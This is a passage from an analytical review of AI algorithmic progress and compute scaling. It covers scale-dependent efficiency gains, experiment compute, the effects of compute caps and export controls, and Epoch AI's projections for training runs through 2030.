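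Training data may explain some of the differences in efficiency between developers' models. A commenter on Byrnes's essay compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms, but Byrnes suggested that the data could explain it. Gopher's training collection included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as the collection used for the other two. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that differences between developers can outweigh two years of published progress.

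Ho thinks that better data accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency. One reason is that models improved a lot in the year before his review even though training compute didn't grow much, which is hard to explain by gains that require larger runs. But he isn't sure that data explains all of the progress, because some estimates meant to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data still show very fast progress.

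The answer also depends on which estimate of progress we are trying to explain. The 2024 estimate of about 3 times a year is based on loss on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles, and training on text chosen to teach mathematics or programming does little to reduce that loss. Better data is more likely to explain the higher rates found in studies that use benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

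In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so a weak model may gain nothing.

For example, suppose the model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model will solve about 96% of the problems at least once and have plenty of successes to learn from. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will solve fewer than 1% of them, and nearly all the computation will be wasted. A better base model could therefore make the same method useful where it previously wasn't.

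Ho similarly argues in the Epoch AI review that training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2 but is probably very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. This would be an extreme case of a gain that depends on scale.

Scale also matters within reinforcement learning. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which improvements to the learning algorithm changed the slope of the training curves, so the better algorithms' advantage depends on how much compute the developer spends on reinforcement learning. An improvement could also depend on the separate compute used to train the base model.

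No clean gain function exists for reinforcement learning. Calculating one would require knowing how much ordinary training would match the result at each scale. For some difficult tasks, no realistic amount might be enough, which would leave the gain undefined. Developers publish little about the compute they use for this stage, and the resulting models use more compute to answer each question. The estimate that reasoning models gained the equivalent of 10 times more training compute comes from particular benchmarks and doesn't describe how the gain changes with scale. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year for all improvements made after the initial training, but hasn't explained how it reached that figure.

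### Progress without larger training runs

If algorithms improve only because runs get larger, a new model should be no better than an old one that used the same compute. The most direct test of this is Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which each took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ho used the scores of other GPT models on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. The estimated gain was 2 to 5 times a year, or about 30 to 3,000 times over the roughly five years between the two releases.

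Both models are transformers with equal compute, so the growth of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM can't explain the difference. Even the low end is far above the gain of 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to all the fixed improvements up to 2023. Something other than larger runs made the newer model better, and the obvious candidates are better data, mixture-of-experts and training for reasoning. However, gpt-oss-20b may have learned from the outputs of a bigger model, in which case its own training compute leaves out part of the computation behind its performance. Later developers could also prepare for MMLU, since it is a well-known test.

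The nanoGPT speedrun holds scale fixed more strictly. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, to a set loss on a set dataset as quickly as possible. They can't choose a more convenient benchmark or a larger model. But the contest measures time, so it also rewards changes that speed up training without reducing the number of operations. One record in 2024 was 9% faster only because the participant had installed a newer version of PyTorch, the software library used for training. Another improvement came from a faster way to calculate attention.

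Some of the contest's improvements transfer to much larger models. Participants introduced Muon early on, and developers later used it for models with around a trillion parameters. However, Muon relies on an approximate calculation, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* found that the version used in the nanoGPT experiments stays accurate for most layers as models grow but would fail in some of the later layers of a frontier model. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate version. Improvements that suit only a 124-million-parameter model may not transfer at all, so the contest's overall speedup can't be used as an estimate of the gain at frontier scale.

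Byrnes roughly breaks down the savings in a similar case, nanochat, which matched GPT-2 at a much lower cost. He guesses that, besides cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 5, more efficient use of the chips by 2.5, and better data by 8. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. That is slower than the usual estimate of 3 times a year, but nanochat is far too small to benefit from anything that works only at large scale.

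### Byrnes's reading of the record

Byrnes concludes that, apart from the transformer and the better balance between model size and data, the core learning algorithm has improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. He puts the other advances in different categories: better data, techniques that let models handle longer texts, more efficient use of hardware, and changes such as reinforcement learning that are hard to express as efficiency gains.

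This conflicts with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put progress at about 4 times a year in 2025. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication delays between them reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, they might report a gain of 1.5 times. But a forecaster who counts the extra chips at 60% use has already included that gain.

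Published figures listed by a commenter on the essay support this point. In training, developers achieved 30% of their chips' capacity for a 2019 model on a single chip, 46% for a Google model in 2022, and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Much of the engineering work over those years went into preventing losses as the number of chips grew. Larger runs require such work, but it can't multiply efficiency year after year, because use of the chips can't exceed 100%.

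Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience training language models, whereas Amodei can see Anthropic's unpublished methods. His estimate relies heavily on the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and one commenter argued that tests that small could easily miss large gains.

The mixture-of-experts figure is the easiest part to check against newer evidence. Replacing Byrnes's threefold gain with the sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues found near 10^22 FLOP raises the total gain since 2018 from about 9-fold to 21-fold, or from about 30% to 46% a year. Using their extrapolated 14-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP raises the total to 42-fold, or about 60% a year. Byrnes's estimate is probably too low for large runs, but even 60% a year is well short of tripling every year. Data and reinforcement learning would have to contribute nearly another doubling each year to reach that rate.

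## How much does finding better algorithms depend on experiment compute?

A gain function describes how much a method helps once researchers have found it. A forecast for 2030 also needs the rate at which they will find new methods. Researchers test most ideas by training models, so slower growth in experiment compute could lead to fewer discoveries. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how governments could police such research, no public evidence establishes how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

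### If compute alone sets the pace

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute, E, is the only input to algorithmic progress. Dividing their equation for the algorithmic multiplier A by A itself gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If the top of the fraction rises faster than the bottom, A grows faster, which makes the bottom rise faster too. A's growth rate settles when the top and bottom rise at the same rate, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly, so they ignore it.

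They measure capability by the time horizon, a statistic from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research and development compute also grew at a steady rate. If training and experiment compute stay in proportion, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.)

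This conclusion holds only if the time horizon responds to training compute the same way at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested that on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On a log-log plot, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models with a poor balance of size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

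The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and compute alone would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that. Training compute grew only about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for algorithms (95% interval 1.9 to 37). Unlike the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, this one includes the later stages of training, but its slope comes from just two model families.

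The test supports the link between training compute and capability, but it provides no evidence about the model's assumption that experiment compute leads to discoveries. The historical trends can't confirm that assumption either, because almost anything that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 would fit them equally well.

#### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under the model, an AI system that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would on the old trend. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

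Easier milestones have shorter delays because AI reaches them before most of the slowdown. A week-long time horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years late. But the Llama and Qwen lines flatten slightly at the top. If that reflects a real decline in the returns to compute, the delay for week-long tasks also becomes seven years. These dates illustrate how the model works and aren't firm forecasts. They assume that compute growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate indefinitely, and that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute.

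### Adding researchers to the model

Algorithmic progress also depends on researchers, whose number could keep growing at the same rate even if compute growth slows. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute with a mixture of compute and labour, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight based on estimates for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

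Whitfill and colleagues conclude that labour changes their predictions little. That is true of the time horizon, which depends on effective compute, because raw compute growth slows by half in both versions. Labour matters much more for the algorithmic factor alone. The table applies their estimates, including a λ/β of 0.95, to three rates of compute growth.

| Yearly growth in experiment compute | Algorithmic progress, compute only | Algorithmic progress, compute and labour |
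|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.7 times a year | 2.1 times a year |
| 2 times | 1.9 times a year | 1.7 times a year |
| None | none in the long run | 1.3 times a year |

When compute growth halves, the rate of algorithmic progress falls by half in the compute-only version, but by only about 30% in the version that also includes labour. The two versions start from different rates because they use the same value of λ/β. Raising λ/β in the second version to match the historical rate would not change the 30% figure.

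### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The version with labour assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly a company shifts towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If it is above one, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below one, hiring more researchers eventually achieves almost nothing unless compute grows as well.

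They got opposite answers depending on how they measured research compute. When they counted raw operations, the elasticity was 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about 2.6% more compute per researcher. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and counted how many of those each company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

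The same history supports both answers because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. So the disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant for a decade, even though that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, which helps explain why the equation fits 98% of the variation. The first estimate is fragile too. When they calculated compute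 prices differently, the elasticity dropped from 2.58 to below one (0.89).

#### How low could the ceiling be?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how fast research could go with unlimited researchers and today's compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below one, progress has a maximum speed. With labour and compute weighted equally, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap progress at twice its present speed. At about 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, the cap would be about 6 times the present speed, and at 0.83 it would be 32 times. The cap is very sensitive to the elasticity, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity are far too uncertain to determine the cap.

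Forethought thinks figures from factories understate how well researchers can do without extra compute. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a failing one early. The factory data also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

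Better judgement can save some compute. For example, *TasteVal* (2026) found that the AI model Claude Opus 5.0, acting as the researcher, used experimental compute more efficiently when it reasoned for longer. But these savings don't show that researchers could manage for years with a fixed amount of compute.

Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train twice as many models of a given capability with the same chips. This argument is weaker if gains grow with training scale, because the small models used in experiments then benefit least. For example, the switch from LSTMs to transformers greatly reduced the compute needed for experiments at 10^18 FLOP, but fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the efficiency gain was 40 times as large for runs at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

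#### Do experiments have to grow with training runs?

A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of them, since developers use the efficiency to train better models at the same size. Forethought answers that the world's AI chips have been able to run fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If researchers needed these experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it doesn't seem to have.

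But measured algorithmic progress could stay steady even as researchers make fewer new discoveries, because the benefits of some older methods also grow with training scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow.

### What developers spend on experiments

Leading developers act as if experiments are very valuable. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports that put OpenAI's training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion.

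The most expensive final run was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges give a total cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the upper figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact cost of this run.

Epoch's figures imply that everything apart from final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs, while Whitfill and Wu assume that research uses one-third as much compute as training. The two ratios may be compatible. Whitfill and Wu's comes from OpenAI's accounting categories, and nobody outside the company knows what it counts as training, which may include trial runs and models that OpenAI never released.

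Final training runs also account for a minority of research and development compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock market filings to estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. A company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have already tested, so it might need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is too close to OpenAI's to support it, and each figure is highly uncertain.

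These shares overstate how much computation goes into testing ideas. Some of the money pays for synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Developers evidently expect experiments to be worth the money, but the spending doesn't measure how much progress they would lose with half the budget.

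In 2025, OpenAI's compute budgets for final training runs and for experiments briefly moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's research and development compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. GPT-5 was the more capable model on most tests. We would expect this if experiments can drive progress without larger final runs, but it is only one case, and OpenAI had also shifted its effort towards the later stages of training.

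### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute individual discoveries took, which spending totals don't show. It covers 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper. The table gives some examples.

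| Innovation | Year | Compute reported (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

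Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Training runs grew faster. At the rate of 4.2-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the compute behind a typical innovation shrank about 35-fold relative to a typical training run between 2017 and 2024. This supports Forethought's view that experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest training runs.

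A developer whose experiment compute grew fourfold a year could still run more of these projects each year, even as each project required more compute. If its compute stopped growing and the compute needed per project kept rising 2.5-fold a year, it could run 60% fewer each year. That need might not keep rising, though, since researchers probably ran bigger experiments partly because they had the chips.

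Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Either a cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap at the capacity of 8 H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

#### Which half would have survived?

About half of the 36 innovations fit under the compute cap, but they matter less for effective compute than that share suggests. Thirteen of the 36 perform mathematically equivalent operations in a more practical way, for instance by splitting the work between many chips. They save time or memory, or make very large runs possible, but they don't reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. If GPT-2's training compute was about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, 19 innovations fit under the cap, including 11 of these 13. Only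 8 of the other 23 fit, or about a third.

Newer innovations used even more compute. All 11 in the catalogue from 2023 and 2024 that change what a model learns or how precisely it calculates used more than 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and eight of them used more than 6 × 10^22. The result for 8 H100s is also less reliable because only 23 of the 36 entries list the hardware used, and most of the largest experiments are among those that don't.

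However, a count gives every innovation the same weight. The transformer fits easily under the GPT-2 cap and accounts for most of the progress up to 2023 in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule exceeds the cap, but its gain in the same reconstruction is only 3.7-fold. The cap would therefore have allowed much more than half of the progress in that period.

#### Compute used and compute needed

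Barnett's totals leave out a lot of compute. They include only the experiments that researchers reported, so they exclude failed attempts and the earlier studies that each innovation built on. They also omit most later tests at larger scale, which can take far more compute than the original work. The catalogue excludes innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed and used only in their own closed models.

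On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to economise. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 10^23 FLOP to find their rule, yet Porian and colleagues later arrived at nearly the same one with models of no more than 901 million parameters. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. Under a strict compute cap, researchers would run smaller tests and give up on bad ideas sooner. They might also turn to innovations that help small models.

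### How a cheap discovery can need large runs

Barnett's figures and the finding that the largest gains depend on training scale can both be right, as the transformer shows. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP across all the models they reported, less than a three-hundredth of the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of a single training run in 2023. But most of the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM came later, rising from 77-fold in 2017 to about 1,300-fold in 2023.

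The compute needed to notice a better method depends on its gain in the experiment, which may differ from the gain in the final run that determines its eventual value. The transformer was easy to notice because it overtakes the LSTM at only about 10^13 FLOP, so practically any experiment would have favoured it.

A method that overtakes its predecessor only at 10^22 FLOP would be much harder to find. Suppose the old method has a scaling exponent of 0.08 and the new one 0.10. The new method's reducible loss is then about 20% higher in a test at 10^18 FLOP, and still about 10% higher at 10^20. A researcher who runs only one test will probably abandon the new method, but one who runs tests at several scales can see the gap shrink by about 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, and predict that the two methods will perform equally at 10^22 FLOP.

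Such a prediction requires careful work. If the researcher measures the difference between the exponents as 0.015 instead of 0.02, the predicted crossing moves from 10^22 to almost 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Poor settings in the larger tests could hide the trend completely, as the dispute over optimisers showed. So small experiments can be enough, but only if the method scales predictably and researchers are willing to pursue it while it still performs worse than the alternative.

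Nobody knows how many useful methods are of this kind. Barnett's catalogue can't be used to estimate the number, because it contains only successes and would omit any method that looked bad in every test researchers had enough compute to run. Josephson suggests that leading companies avoid this problem by running experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. These experiments are small by the companies' standards but much larger than most researchers could run a few years ago.

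In its note on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought adds that larger experiments make such algorithms easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built version would stand out today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. More compute would then partly replace the skill needed to recognise a good idea. Training scale can therefore speed up discovery in a way that a simple count of experiments misses.

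### What limits on compute would do

Limiting the size of training runs would have different effects from limiting a developer's total compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its supporters worry that algorithmic progress would undermine the cap, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years.

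Forethought argues that this rate is too high for a world with a cap, because part of it came from using old methods in ever larger runs. At the slower rate it calculated for a fixed training scale, which doubles every 13 months, the increase over five years would be about 25-fold. Without another change as large as the switch to transformers, the fixed gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would add less than a factor of two. That figure is probably much too low, because it leaves out better data and reinforcement learning. Even so, the cap would remain more effective than its supporters fear, and they would have less reason to ban algorithmic research as well.

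The cap would do little to prevent discoveries. None of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so none needed a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Researchers could keep looking for methods that work below the cap, and could find some that would be more valuable above it. If the cap were later lifted, developers could immediately use those methods in larger runs, and effective compute would jump.

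The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while slowing algorithmic progress, looks harder to sustain. Forethought mentions a proposal of this kind, in which runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, known methods would become more valuable as runs grew, even without further research, and undiscovered ones would become easier to notice.

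To slow discovery itself, a government would have to set a very low limit on total compute. A cap on hardware restricts research less than it appears to, because researchers can run the same chips for longer. At 40% of their peak speed, 8 H100s perform about 10^23 operations a year. That is more than the reported total for 29 of the 36 innovations, though some of those required many chips at once. Barnett expects such limits to restrict research more in future. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, excluding those that need almost no operations, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

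#### DeepSeek-V3 and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers provide a partial test of the effects of a chip shortage. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. According to Josephson, the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek achieved strong results with about an eleventh of the chip time by using mixture-of-experts, lower-precision arithmetic, and a form of attention that needs less memory.

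Josephson expects export controls to slow progress, because the most valuable methods need large-scale testing. Barnett thinks the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, since those countries already have enough chips for the experiments in the catalogue.

DeepSeek's record mostly supports Barnett on the controls, but it is little evidence about stricter caps. Five of the catalogued innovations in V3 came from DeepSeek, and the experiments reported for them total about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is over 300 times GPT-2's training compute and about 13,000 times the experiment compute reported for the transformer. DeepSeek had far less compute than its American competitors, but it could still run experiments that any of the stricter caps Barnett considers would have ruled out.

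DeepSeek also relied on other organisations' discoveries, which account for 12 of the 17 innovations Barnett counts in V3. Suppose two developers both increase their experiment compute fourfold a year, but one always has an eleventh of the other's. In the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, if each relied only on its own discoveries, their algorithms would improve at the same rate, but the smaller developer's would be about 21 months behind and a tenth as efficient. DeepSeek's results are hard to reconcile with a gap that large, and borrowed ideas are an obvious explanation.

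When one company or country is short of chips, it can still use what others discover and publish. If experiment compute grows more slowly everywhere, there will be fewer discoveries to borrow. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that algorithms would keep improving at their old rate if the whole industry's compute growth slowed before 2030.

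## How much raw compute could a training run use in 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, but mostly left aside whether developers would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

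### From chips to FLOP

A run's training compute depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are, what share of their top speed they achieve (the utilisation), and how long the run lasts. An H100 can perform up to 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a developer runs 200,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 91 days, or 7.9 million seconds, the total is:

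200,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

The same chips would do about half as much computation with 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. Newer chips are faster, so Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined top speed.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and supporting equipment, each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, so Llama's run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, developers to double that efficiency by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by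 a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch projected that US data centres would have about 30 GW of power for AI by 2030. If the largest developer had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, though spread over several sites.

The run would also need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the global supply, so that supply would have to be about 100 million. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the packaging process that joins it to the processor. Silicon wafers were less of a problem.

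Epoch estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 25-trillion-parameter model, which would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, video and audio raise this data limit.

The last constraint is latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of training. A model has to finish adjusting its parameters for one batch of text before it starts on the next, which limits how many batches it can process in a given time. For example, data centres spread across the United States would need about 0.11 seconds to exchange results after each batch, which allows about 240 million batches in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the limit would be about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so distance alone isn't a serious obstacle. Delays within the hardware could set a lower limit.

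| Constraint | Epoch's range for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays within the training hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

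Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Both now look less restrictive than they did in 2024. OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027, some of it abroad. That is about a third of what Epoch projected for all US AI data centres in 2030. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027.

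### The largest runs of 2026

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, has the most training compute of any model with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and fourfold yearly growth from there would reach almost exactly Grok 4's level by July 2025.

Estimates for newer models are rougher. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest pretraining runs behind 2026 models used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This estimate assumes about 200,000 H100s or similar hardware, running for three months at 40% utilisation. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably a run of this size.

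A second estimate comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on just over 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so a three-month run at 40% utilisation would use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The total would be half that if OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, or double if the run lasted six months. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would give about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026. Both estimates are below that, but the gap is within their likely error.

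Reinforcement learning adds to the compute a training run uses. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later stages, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They then began to expand reinforcement learning quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have matched pretraining compute in eight months, but it seems to have taken longer. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining.

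Even so, the later stages became very important. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvements came from the later stages alone. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining in its model Composer 1.5. This is weak evidence about the largest developers, which don't publish how they divide their compute. If they now use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, their total training compute is twice the pretraining figure.

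### The case for continued growth

Developers already plan to have enough hardware to quadruple training compute again. PC Gamer reports that 400,000 chips are due to come online for OpenAI's next models. Running them for as long as in the GPT-6 Astra estimate would give about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as Nesov's forecast for 2027.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest site was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Meta plans one with 3.7 million by early 2028. A three-month training run using that whole site could reach about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, more than ten times the compute of the largest runs of 2026.

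Developers could also use a larger share of their compute for a single run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million). GPT-6 Astra's chips amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of that total.

Spending hasn't slowed much so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its revenue has also grown quickly, which makes it easier to raise money for more compute.

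### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

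Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while they can take more chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20%, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by mid-2029. Their growth has to slow before then unless chip production speeds up.

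#### How long a run can last

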